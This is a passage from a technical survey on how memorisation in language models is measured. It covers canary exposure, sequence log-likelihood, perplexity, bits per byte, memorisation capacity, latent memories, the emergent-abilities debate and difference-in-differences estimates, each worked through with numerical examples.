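An exposure of 10 means that about one candidate in 1,000 is at least as probable as the canary. Exposure doesn't measure how much more probable the canary is than the rest, but it is also easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's email autocompletion, and found an exposure of 10 for a canary they had inserted 10,000 times. They describe the canary as 1,000 times more likely than another random phrase, which doesn't follow from its exposure.

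Scoring every candidate often takes too much computation. One can instead rank the canary among a random sample of unused canaries, but exposure then cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the sample size, or 8 for a sample of 256. One can also fit a curve to the sample's log-likelihoods and extrapolate. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) compares both approaches with 256 unused canaries and finds that they perform similarly.

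A fitted estimate of exposure can exceed the true maximum, which helps distinguish a canary that barely ranks first from one that leads by a wide margin. In tests with about $2^{30}$ candidates, Carlini and colleagues could always extract the canary when exposure was above 33, and never when it was below 31. Their search explored the most probable partial sequences first and needed the model's probabilities, so these thresholds do not apply to someone who can only read the model's output.

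### Reading exposure

Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates the exposure to expect when a model has memorised nothing. A canary is then equally likely to have any rank, so its median rank is the middle one, which gives an exposure of 1. The mean exposure is higher, about 1.44, because a few canaries rank near the top by luck and have large exposures. A quarter of the canaries will have an exposure above 2. Jagielski recommends comparing results with these baselines and prefers the median because outliers affect it less.

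By these baselines, text the model has never seen rarely has an exposure of 0, because a canary with that score has ranked last. An exposure of 0 therefore should not be equated with no memorisation, though this reading is common and appears in *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), an audit of models that predict people's movements.

Jagielski also connects exposure with membership inference. Suppose the median exposure of a set of canaries is 5, and an attacker guesses that every sequence scoring better than the median canary was in the training data. The attacker correctly identifies half of the canaries, but also wrongly flags $2^{-5}$, or about 3%, of comparable sequences that were not in the training data. The hit rate is then 16 times the false-alarm rate.

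This ratio limits how strong a privacy guarantee the training method can have. Differential privacy, a formal guarantee of this kind, has a parameter $\varepsilon$ for which smaller values mean stronger protection. It requires the hit rate to be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-alarm rate, so

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln 2\,(\text{median exposure}-1)$$

For a median exposure of 5, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 2.8. If each canary occurred four times in training, the bound for a single occurrence is a quarter of that, 0.7. Both figures need a correction for sampling error, because the rates come from a limited number of canaries and comparison sequences. Instead of using exposure, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, directly measure the success of membership inference and how often the model completes a canary from its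 opening.

A canary's exposure depends partly on when it appears in training and how often other canaries appear. Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on tasks such as rewriting emails and inserted canaries containing secret codes. In Qwen3-1.7B, canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.3 when they appeared in the first fifth of training and 6.8 when the same canaries appeared in the last fifth. In GPT-OSS-20B, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when all canaries appeared equally often and 13.3, the maximum, when other canaries appeared more often.

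Whether the model could copy the code from its input had the largest effect on exposure. When GPT-OSS-20B had to produce the code from memory, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances. When the input contained the code, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, close to the chance level of 1, because the model had learned to copy the code instead of storing it. Low exposure for canaries of one design is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised secrets that appear in its training data in another form.

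## Sequence log-likelihood

Rank shows whether a model gives other tokens a higher probability than the true one, but not how much higher. Sequence log-likelihood is calculated from the true tokens' probabilities, so it reflects any change in one of them, even one that doesn't change the order of the tokens.

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of two events together is that of the first times that of the second given the first. The probability of a text is therefore the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

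$$\ell(x)=\ln p(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Each term is zero or negative because no probability exceeds 1. A score of 0 would mean that the model assigned every token a probability of 1, and the score has no lower limit.

The exponential of the score, $e^{\ell(x)}$, is the probability of generating the text by sampling from the model at temperature 1. To generate the text, every draw must produce the true token, and each term in the sum is the log-probability of one such draw.

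Other sampling methods change these probabilities, but top-*k* sampling never lowers the probability of a token it keeps. If it keeps every true token, the probability of generating the sequence is therefore at least $e^{\ell}$.

Very small probabilities are approximate, because networks compute with limited precision and the rounding errors add up. Cooper and colleagues calculated a generation probability of about $10^{-14}$% for one passage of an unseen novel and trusted only the exponent.

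### Whole texts and suffixes

The score of a text is the score of its prefix $c$ plus the score of its suffix $y$ given that prefix:

$$\ell(c,y)=\ell(c)+\ell(y\mid c)$$

With "Our landlord" as the prefix, the landlord sentence's log-likelihood splits into −6.21 for the prefix and −2.08 for the suffix, "collects teapots", so most of the sentence's improbability lies in the prefix. Someone trying to extract a text supplies the prefix, so research on extraction scores only the suffix. Lesci and colleagues score the whole sequence, which suits their question of how training on a sequence changed the model's predictions of it.

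Whole-text scores include the opening tokens, which the model has to predict from almost no context. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a guide to a widely used testing program, describes the same problem in long documents. A model that reads 2,048 tokens at a time has to process a 4,500-token document in three pieces, and it predicts the first tokens of the second and third pieces without the text before them. A memorised passage that crosses a split will look less well memorised than it is. Overlapping the pieces reduces the effect but takes more passes.

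A suffix's score depends on its prefix. Cooper and colleagues tried prefixes of 25 to 800 tokens on four books and could generally extract more 50-token suffixes with longer prefixes, though the gains became smaller. Where the researcher cuts the text also matters, because tokenising the prefix and suffix separately can produce different tokens from tokenising the whole text. It is safer to tokenise first and cut afterwards.

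### Sum, mean and perplexity

Adding tokens to a text can only lower its log-likelihood, so a long text that a model knows well may score worse than a short one it has never seen. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers divide by the number of tokens. They often report the result as perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}(x)=e^{-\ell(x)/N}$$

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the true tokens' probabilities. For the landlord sentence, the mean log-probability is −2.07 and the perplexity is about 8, the same as if the model had split its probability equally among eight tokens, including the true one, at every position.

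Measuring how likely a model is to generate a text requires the sum of the token log-probabilities, not their mean. Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token suffix as extracted if its generation probability is at least 0.1%, a threshold equivalent to a geometric mean probability of 87.1% per token. A 100-token suffix with the same geometric mean has the same perplexity, but its generation probability is one in a million.

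The perplexity of a dataset is usually computed from the average log-likelihood per token across all documents. Long documents therefore count for more than short ones, and a model could memorise one short document without visibly changing the perplexity.

### Two suffixes compared

Suppose a model scores two 50-token suffixes. In suffix A, every true token has a probability of 0.9 and ranks first. In suffix B, 49 true tokens have a probability of 0.99 and rank first, while one has a probability of 0.3 and ranks second.

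| Score | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy | 100% | 98% |
| Average rank | 1 | 1.02 |
| Exact generation by greedy decoding | yes | no |
| Sequence log-likelihood | −5.27 | −1.70 |
| Mean log-probability per token | −0.105 | −0.034 |
| Perplexity | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Generation probability at temperature 1 | 0.5% | 18% |

Greedy decoding reproduces only A, but sampling produces B about 36 times as often as A. For A, sampling has a 10% chance of picking a wrong token at each of 50 positions, so it rarely gets all 50 right. In B, only one token is likely to be missed, and sampling picks it 30% of the time. B closely resembles the Pythia 12B suffix that Hayes and colleagues reported, which has one token at rank 2 and a generation probability of 16.2%.

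Token accuracy and token rank treat all first-ranked tokens alike, whatever their probability, so a suffix can score perfectly on both and still be very unlikely to be sampled. If all 50 true tokens of a suffix ranked first with a probability of 0.3 each, greedy decoding would reproduce the suffix every time, while plain sampling would do so about once in $10^{26}$ attempts.

The advantage of B depends on the temperature. Suppose that at each position a single other token has all the remaining probability. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of generating A rises to 54%, while that of B falls to 15%. The lower temperature favours first-ranked tokens, so it raises the probability of every token in A but lowers that of the one token in B that is not ranked first. Log-likelihood therefore predicts how often a model generates a text under plain sampling, but it can rank two texts wrongly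 for other settings.

### Different tokenizers

Suppose two models both give "teapots" a probability of 0.25 after "Our landlord collects". One treats the word as a single token, with a log-probability of −1.39. The other splits it into "tea" and "pots" and gives each token a probability of 0.5, which is a log-probability of −0.69. The summed log-probability is the same for both models, but the second has half the loss per token and a perplexity of 2 instead of 4.

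Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers therefore often divide by the number of bytes, $B$, which depends only on the text. They also convert nats to bits by dividing by $\ln 2$:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{-\ell(x)}{B\ln 2}=\frac{N}{B}\times\frac{-\ell(x)}{N\ln 2}$$

The landlord sentence has 29 bytes and scores 0.41 bits per byte. *Lessons from the Trenches* recommends this measure as independent of the tokenizer.

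Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, dispute that bits per byte is independent of the tokenizer. They consider untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary roughly the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so a measure independent of the tokenizer should score them all alike. But a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte and more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, untrained models had the lowest bits per byte with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. With two published tokenizers that each had a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the scores of untrained models differed by 0.88 bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can simultaneously give untrained models equal scores, give identical predictions equal scores, and give the best score only to the true distribution.

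When two models use different tokenizers, the total log-likelihood of a passage still gives the probability that each model generates it in its own tokens. It does not show which model learned more from the passage, because one may have assigned it a higher likelihood before training on it. Counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without the passage, avoids this problem if those models share a tokenizer, because any initial advantage is the same in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

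The total log-likelihood slightly understates the probability of a text. A model could write "teapots" as one token or as several, but *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) points out that the usual score counts only the split the tokenizer would choose. Adding up the probabilities of every possible split is impractical.

### Log-likelihood as code length

A model that predicts a text well can also compress it. An arithmetic coder is a program that converts a text into bits with the help of a model's predictions, using fewer bits for tokens the model expects. Anyone with the same model can reverse the process. The compressed text takes up

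$$-\log_2 p(x)=\frac{-\ell(x)}{\ln 2}$$

bits, as Tan, Du and Feng (2026) explain in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, apart from a negligible overhead. Suffix A takes 7.6 bits and suffix B 2.4. Without a model's predictions, 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 would take about 748.

Code length also limits the number of misses. A true token that does not rank first has a probability of at most one half, so it adds at least one bit to the code length. Suffix B, at 2.4 bits, can therefore contain at most two misses. A suffix with a code length below one bit contains none, so greedy decoding will reproduce it.

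Sequence log-likelihood, expressed in bits, can measure partial memorisation. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit identifiers in the data for fine-tuning a small Qwen model. Under a uniform guess, such an identifier has a negative log-likelihood of 26.4 bits. The amount by which the model's figure falls below this is the information it has stored. On average, the model stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits after four appearances and 23.8 after sixteen. (Training passed over the data three times, so the model saw each appearance three times.) Storing 4.5 bits makes an identifier about 23 times as probable as under a uniform guess, but its probability is still only about one in four million. With 23.8 bits stored, the probability is about one in six.

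### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used code length to estimate how much a model can memorise in total. For ordinary text, a short code may mean that the model has stored the text or only that it has learned the language. They removed this ambiguity by training on random sequences, which contain nothing general to learn.

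Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried $\log_2 2{,}048=11$ bits and each sequence carried 704. A model can encode such sequences in fewer than 704 bits on average only if it has stored something about them. If a trained model encodes a sequence in 304 bits, it has memorised 400 bits of it. The model's total memorisation is the sum of these reductions over the training set.

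Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps each, using five random seeds. As they increased the number of training sequences, total memorisation rose and then levelled off. They took this plateau as the model's capacity, which grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 20 million parameters can hold about 72 million bits, or about 100,000 of these sequences in full.

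Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used little of the extra space for memorisation. All these figures are lower bounds, because a better training procedure might have stored more. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model for longer, the amount it stored rose from 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps to 3.95 after 256,000.

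The figure also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts the test to random labels instead of random token sequences and reports about 0.78 bits per parameter.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) question whether a model's capacity grows only in proportion to its size. They trained small models on up to 49,920 random facts and tuned the training settings extensively. The number of facts a model could memorise grew exponentially with its width (the length of the vectors it computes with). They attribute earlier findings of linear growth to too little tuning and training.

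Their finding conflicts less with the 3.6 bits than it seems to. Basareh and colleagues count a fact as memorised if the correct answer ranks first, so they measure accuracy, not code length. They also count the table of token vectors separately from the other parameters, and in their experiments this table grows with the number of facts. At a fixed numerical precision, a model cannot store more bits than its parameters contain, so its total capacity cannot grow faster than its total number of parameters.

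Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise individual texts until their capacity is full. When trained on more data, they memorise less of each text and begin to generalise. The texts they memorised most contained rare tokens.

### What the total leaves out

A single badly predicted token can dominate the sum. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to 49 of the true tokens in a 50-token suffix and one in a billion to the remaining one, a surname. The suffix's log-likelihood is −21.2, of which the surname contributes −20.7. A suffix in which every true token has a probability of 0.65 has nearly the same log-likelihood, −21.5, even though the model predicts all but one token of the first suffix almost perfectly and every token of the second with only moderate confidence. The logarithm softens the effect of a single token. A token with a probability of one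 in a million lowers the sum only twice as much as one with a probability of one in a thousand, whereas average rank can change a thousandfold.

Large gains can be just as concentrated. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, calculated each token's gain by subtracting its log-probability under a reference model from its log-probability under the model under study. The reference model was competent in the subject matter but had less exposure to the texts. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, 10% of the positions accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total gain.

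Zhang, Shang and Li leave positions where the reference model did better out of that total, because losses there would cancel gains elsewhere. Suppose that, between two points in training, a surname's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.10 while the probabilities of ten other tokens each fall from 0.50 to 0.40. The surname gains 2.30 nats and the other tokens lose 2.23 in total. The sequence log-likelihood barely changes, although the model is now ten times as likely to produce the surname at that point in the text.

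Researchers can avoid both problems by keeping each token's log-probability, which the same pass through the network produces. These values still don't show what the model learned from the text, since some tokens are probable only because they are easy to predict. Zhang, Shang and Li tested whether differences measured on one pair of Pythia models could locate the positions where training on a text had helped a larger Pythia model. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the differences scored 0.95 and the model's confidence alone scored 0.48. For membership inference, some researchers weight the tokens unequally. *TRAP* (2026) describes one such method, Min-K%, as an average over only the least probable tokens.

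All of this requires access to token probabilities. Open-weight models provide them, but *Lessons from the Trenches* notes that many companies withhold or restrict them for models they offer over the internet. In that case, an outsider can estimate a generation probability only by sampling repeatedly and counting matches. This is easy for suffix B, which appears about once in five or six attempts, but the suffix with the improbable surname would take more than a billion attempts.

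## Why finer scores register smaller effects

Suppose training on a text raises the probability of one true token from 0.02 to 0.03, while the model's first choice at that position stays at 0.40. The true token's log-probability rises by ln(0.03/0.02), or 0.41 nats, and the sequence log-likelihood rises by the same amount. The token's rank improves only if other tokens have probabilities between 0.02 and 0.03. If two do, at 0.022 and 0.027, it moves up two places. The model's first choice is still the wrong token, so token accuracy does not change and exact generation under greedy decoding still fails.

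### Tokens near the tipping point

The margin of a true token is its log-probability minus that of its strongest rival:

$$m_t=\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\max_{v\neq x_t}\ln p(v\mid x_{<t})$$

A position is a hit when its margin is positive. In the example, training raises the margin from −3.0 to −2.6 nats, so it must rise by more than another 2.6 nats for the position to become a hit.

Now suppose training raises every margin in a long text by a small amount $\delta$. The positions that turn from misses into hits are those with a margin between $-\delta$ and 0. Write $g(0)$ for the density of margins at zero, which is the share of positions per nat of margin close to a tie. Then accuracy changes by

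$$\Delta A\approx\delta\,g(0)$$

If the density is 10% per nat and the shift is 0.05 nats, accuracy rises by half a percentage point, or five positions in 1,000, so most 50-token suffixes would show no change.

Log-likelihood changes at nearly every position. If training raises the true token's logit by $\delta$ and leaves the other logits alone, the margin rises by $\delta$ and the log-probability by

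$$\Delta\ln p\approx\delta\,(1-p)$$

Tokens contribute little only if they were already almost certain. In a 1,000-token text whose true tokens have an average probability of 0.5, the same shift of 0.05 adds 25 nats to the sum. Accuracy also changes in proportion to $\delta$ on average, but the change comes entirely from the few positions where the true token is nearly tied for most probable.

How far the true token's rank moves depends on how many other tokens have similar probabilities. Under the power law described earlier, with an exponent of 1.8, a shift of 0.05 nats improves a token's rank by about 3%. A token at rank 1,000 moves up about 27 places, while only about one in four tokens at rank 10 moves up one place.

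When a token near the tipping point becomes a hit, exact generation changes only if every other token in the suffix is already a hit. Suppose each of 50 tokens is independently a hit with probability $A$, so that the model reproduces the suffix with probability $A^{50}$. At 61% accuracy, that is about one in 50 billion, and another percentage point makes no visible difference. At 98%, the model reproduces 36% of suffixes, and another point raises this to 61%. Exact generation can therefore change much more than accuracy does when a model has nearly memorised the text. In practice, misses cluster in some suffixes, so the actual numbers differ.

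These results follow from the definitions and the stated simplifications, so no experiment is needed to establish them. They do not yet show whether a researcher could detect the effect.

### Effect and noise

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed give slightly different scores to the same text. To detect the effect of training on that text, a researcher has to distinguish it from this variation. How easily they can do so depends on the size of the effect divided by the standard deviation of the variation. If this ratio halves, the researcher needs four times as much text for the same certainty.

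Suppose each margin in the 1,000-token example also varies randomly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. The average margin then has a standard deviation of 0.006, so a shift of 0.05 is about eight times the noise. The ratio for log-likelihood is similar if the factor $1-p$ does not vary much. For accuracy, about 11 positions turn into hits and six into misses. The net gain averages five hits with a standard deviation of four, so the ratio is only 1.2. Token accuracy would need about 40 times as much text to detect the effect as well as the average margin does.

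A finer score loses this advantage if its noise grows faster than its response. Suppose training moves 30 true tokens in a 1,000-token text from rank 2 to rank 1. The text also contains ten rare names with ranks around 10,000, which vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2,000.

| Score | Effect of training | Standard deviation between runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy | 3 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points | 7.5 |
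| Average rank | 0.03 places | 6.3 places | 0.005 |

The ten names contribute almost all the noise in the average rank, even though training on the text did not affect them. Detecting the change with average rank would take about 2.5 million times as much text as detecting it with accuracy.

Rare tokens affect log-likelihood less, because a 20% change in rank corresponds to only about 0.4 nats under the power law. But if a single token's probability falls from one in a million in one run to one in a billion in the next, the sum still changes by 6.9 nats, which is more than the 5 nats contributed by 50 tokens that each gain 0.1 nats.

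*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. They compared each benchmark's usual score, such as accuracy or exact match, with the bits per byte of the correct answers. They defined signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and noise as the variation in score among the last checkpoints (saved copies) of one training run. They divided both by the mean score.

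They also tested whether a better ratio leads to better decisions. They first took existing small and large models, each trained on one of 25 collections of text, and counted how often the better of two collections for the small models was also better for the large ones. Guessing would be right half the time. They then predicted the score of a 13-billion-parameter model from much smaller models. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the usual score and the second is for bits per byte.

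| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correct choices | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51% → 90% | 11.9% → 1.9% |
| MBPP (code) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74% → 95% | 1.4% → 1.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73.3% → 72.7% | 0.5% → 1.3% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 → 29.0 | 60% → 62% | 7.6% → 27.8% |

Bits per byte improved the choices on 90% of the benchmarks and the predictions on 73%. The gains were largest on hard tasks, where small models almost never produce a correct answer and the usual score barely distinguishes between them. A higher signal-to-noise ratio does not guarantee a better prediction, as the SQuAD results show. One possible reason is that signal, as defined here, includes any spread between models, even spread that arises because the wording of one training collection happens to be closer to the answers. Heineman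 and colleagues studied ability, so their figures do not apply to memorisation, but signal and noise can be compared in the same way there.

### Log-likelihood is not a refinement of rank

One score refines another if you can compute the second from the first. At a single position, rank refines accuracy, because rank 1 is a hit and every other rank is a miss. Log-probability does not refine rank, because a token's rank can change while its probability stays the same, as in the example of the lighthouse keeper's surname.

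Such a change can determine whether greedy decoding reproduces a text. Suppose the true token stays at 0.30 while the top-ranked token falls from 0.35 to 0.25 and the lost probability spreads over many rare tokens. The true token moves from rank 2 to rank 1 and becomes a hit. If every other token in the suffix was already a hit, greedy decoding now reproduces the entire suffix. The log-likelihood does not reflect this change, because the true token's probability is still 0.30.

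Such changes seem more likely to come from training on other texts, because training on the text itself directly changes the probabilities of its true tokens.

Once averaged over a text, rank no longer determines accuracy either. Two tokens with ranks 1 and 2 have an average rank of 1.5 and an accuracy of 50%. Four tokens with ranks 1, 1, 1 and 3 have the same average rank but an accuracy of 75%.

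### Codes that greedy decoding does not produce

The October 2026 canary study by Schwarzschild and colleagues illustrates how likelihoods can reveal an effect that generated text does not. In one set of experiments, they trained Qwen3 models to rewrite emails, with 64 four-digit codes planted in the target responses. For each code, they checked whether it appeared in the model's greedy continuation and calculated its exposure among all 10,000 possible codes.

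The training input included the code as plain digits, as a binary number, as a sequence of fruit names that encoded the digits, or not at all. The target response always included the plain digits, and the test input never included the code.

After 64 appearances of each code, greedy decoding recovered all 64 codes from the models trained without the code in the input. It recovered none from the models given the code as plain digits or in either of two encoded forms. In the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, however, median exposure stayed near chance for plain digits but lay between chance and the missing-code result for both encoded forms. Training on encoded codes had therefore left a weak trace that greedy decoding did not detect, which may or may not matter in practice.

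Exposure can also establish an effect for a group of canaries when no single result would be convincing. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to answer questions about financial tables and found a median exposure of 2.46 for codes that had appeared 16 times, which corresponds to a rank of about 1,800th out of 10,000. By chance, 18% of codes would rank at least that high, so one such result is weak evidence. But chance would put only about 17 of the 96 measurements at or above this level, and half of them reached it.

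Median exposure reached its maximum after 32 appearances and was the same after 64, although the log-likelihoods of the codes may have kept rising.

Exposure can rise without memorisation. In another test, Schwarzschild and colleagues gave 256 new codes in binary form to models trained on binary inputs. After training in which each training code appeared 64 times, neither the 1.7-billion nor the 4-billion-parameter model produced any of the new codes correctly. Yet on a sample of 64, their median exposures were 4.28 and 4.05 respectively. The models had partly learned to convert binary numbers. Every binary-trained model examined got the first digit right for at least 220 of the 256 codes, and the last digit right for at most 45. A model that always got the first digit right and guessed the other three would have a median exposure of about 4.3. The likelihoods reflected a real effect of training,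 but this effect could not have been memorisation, because the new codes were never in the training data.

### Sequences that seem forgotten

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) looked in ordinary training data for memories that generation tests miss. They used Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, two models whose training data and many checkpoints are public. They selected sequences that occurred only once in training and, to exclude simple repetitive text, kept only those that a standard compression program could shrink by less than 20%.

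They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a sequence and compared its greedy continuation with the sequence's next 64 tokens. They scored the continuation by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. This is more forgiving than exact generation, and an inserted word does not make all later tokens count as errors.

The distances rose and fell between checkpoints with no overall trend. At training step 10,000, some sequences had a distance above 50, which is close to no match, but their distance fell below 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories, because the model had apparently not encountered them again in between.

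To test whether the information was already in the weights at step 10,000, they made 200 copies of the model, added a small amount of random noise to each copy's weights and kept the best continuation for each sequence. This recovered the latent sequences about as well as the later checkpoint did. It did not recover sequences that had never appeared memorised, or sequences the model had not yet encountered. Since all three groups had 200 attempts, luck alone does not explain the difference.

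The unmodified model also gave the latent sequences a markedly higher likelihood than the other two groups. Duan and colleagues therefore propose log-likelihood, in the form of cross-entropy loss, as a simple test for latent memories. Edit distance allows for small errors, but it had missed these sequences because it still depends on the text produced by greedy decoding.

A plausible explanation is that several true tokens have nearly the same probability as their closest rivals, so small changes in the weights can turn them from misses into hits and back while barely changing the log-likelihood. There would have to be a fairly large number of these tokens, because Duan and colleagues also drew 200 samples from the unmodified model at each of four temperatures and did not reliably recover the sequences. Sampling should have succeeded quickly if there were only one near-tie, but with ten true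 tokens at a probability of 0.45 each, it would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts even if all the others were certain.

The evidence that these examples were memorised from a single occurrence is weaker. The search for repeats only counted matches of at least 30 tokens, so it would have missed reworded copies. One example is a blog's disclaimer that product claims "should be verified with the manufacturer", which reads like wording that many sites share. A model could give such text a high likelihood without having memorised that particular page.

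### The dispute over abrupt abilities

Researchers have had a similar argument about emergent abilities, where performance on some tasks stays near zero or chance as models get larger and then rises steeply. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from the choice of score.

Their model assumes that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows. The probability $p$ of getting one token right then rises smoothly too. If a task requires $L$ correct tokens in a row and errors are independent, the two scores are

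$$\text{exact match}\approx p(N)^L,\qquad \text{expected wrong tokens}\approx L\,\big(1-p(N)\big)$$

Suppose three successively larger models get each token of a five-token answer right with probability $p$ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The exact-match rate, $p^5$ if tokens are independent, rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden improvement. Under the same assumption, the probability of generating a 50-token sequence exactly is $p^{50}$, which gives a far steeper curve.

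Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the jumps in exact match became smooth improvements. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. A test with 100 questions is too small to measure an accuracy of 0.1%, so a small model with some ability can appear to have none.

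In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent appeared under two scores, exact string match and a multiple-choice score that counts only the top option. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those scores. A stronger result is that another model family, LaMDA, no longer showed jumps on the same multiple-choice tasks under a continuous score. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported cases of emergent abilities seem to be products of the analysis, not that models cannot have such abilities.

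Some thresholds remain even when scores are continuous. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. On four of 12 datasets, including the English exam questions of MMLU and the Chinese ones of C-Eval, all three models performed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct answer also began to improve only around that point.

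The Brier score, the continuous score that had removed LaMDA's jumps, gave a less clear result because it was already improving before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. Du and colleagues point out that a better score does not always mean better performance. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one at random scores 1.5 on average, while one that spreads it evenly scores 0.75, even though both perform at chance.

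In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) avoided this problem by scoring only the correct option's share of the probability. Across 56 models, performance on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply, while performance on questions in Persian rose smoothly. They then sorted the questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first got worse, while performance on easy questions improved and then declined. These trends roughly cancelled, so the average stayed flat until both groups improved together. Some of this pattern may come from the sorting, because they used the smaller models' results to decide which questions were hard. Even so, it shows that a flat average of a continuous score can hide large changes in its parts, and so can a sequence log-likelihood.

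The strongest evidence for real jumps comes from repeated training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from hundreds of random seeds and tested them on longer numbers than those used in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. To check whether exact-match scoring caused the split, they replaced it with the highest loss of any single token in the answer, and the two groups remained. This loss is a natural continuous counterpart to exact match, because when it is below 0.69 nats, every true token has a probability above one half and greedy decoding must succeed.

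They found that the log-likelihood of the answers also fell into two groups in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, after randomly resetting its last layers 80 times and retraining it each time on a mixture of news and exam questions. In the addition experiments, the share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, so the average over many seeds rose fairly smoothly even where the most common result jumped. A researcher who trains one model at each size could therefore see a jump that is real for those models but would occur at a different size with other seeds.

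Other evidence favours gradual change. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes a re-analysis that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. It covered 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. But pooling so many different models could hide jumps within any one family. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats whether emergent abilities appear suddenly as contested.

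A steep rise in the number of sequences a model reproduces exactly is weak evidence that its memory of them changed abruptly. Plotting the log-likelihood of the same sequences would show whether they had been becoming more probable all along. If the log-likelihood also jumps, the choice of score doesn't explain the jump, and repeated training runs are needed to tell whether the model size or the random seed caused it.

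## Experiments that compare the scores on the same models

Researchers can see how much the choice of score matters by computing several scores for the same models on the same texts. Lesci and colleagues did this for counterfactual memorisation in the Pythia models. They used difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, to estimate how a model would have scored a sequence without training on it.

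### Difference-in-differences

The simplest estimate of memorisation is the average score of sequences the model has trained on minus the average score of held-out sequences, which it never trains on. However, the trained sequences may have been easier to predict from the start. Difference-in-differences removes this initial gap by subtracting the average change in the held-out sequences' scores from the average change in the trained sequences' scores over the same period of training.

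Suppose a model trains on a group of sequences between steps 10,000 and 11,000, where a step is one update of its weights. The table gives invented average log-likelihoods in nats.

| | Step 10,000 | Step 11,000 | Step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained group | −5,150 | −5,090 | −5,040 |
| Held-out group | −5,200 | −5,170 | −5,100 |
| Gap between the groups | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| Gap minus the initial gap | 0 | 30 | 10 |

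By step 11,000, the log-likelihood of the trained group has risen by 60 nats and that of the held-out group by 30. The held-out sequences improved only because the model got better at predicting text in general, so training on the first group accounts for an estimated 30 of its 60 nats. Comparing the two groups at step 11,000 alone would have given an estimate of 80 nats. By step 20,000, the trained group has improved by 110 nats and the held-out group by 100, so only 10 nats of memorisation remain. The trained sequences have a higher log-likelihood than ever, although the model has lost 20 of the 30 nats it gained from training on them.

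Write $g$ for the checkpoint just after the model trains on the group, $g-1$ for the one before and $c$ for the checkpoint at which the researcher measures the effect. With $\bar Y$ for an average score, the estimate is

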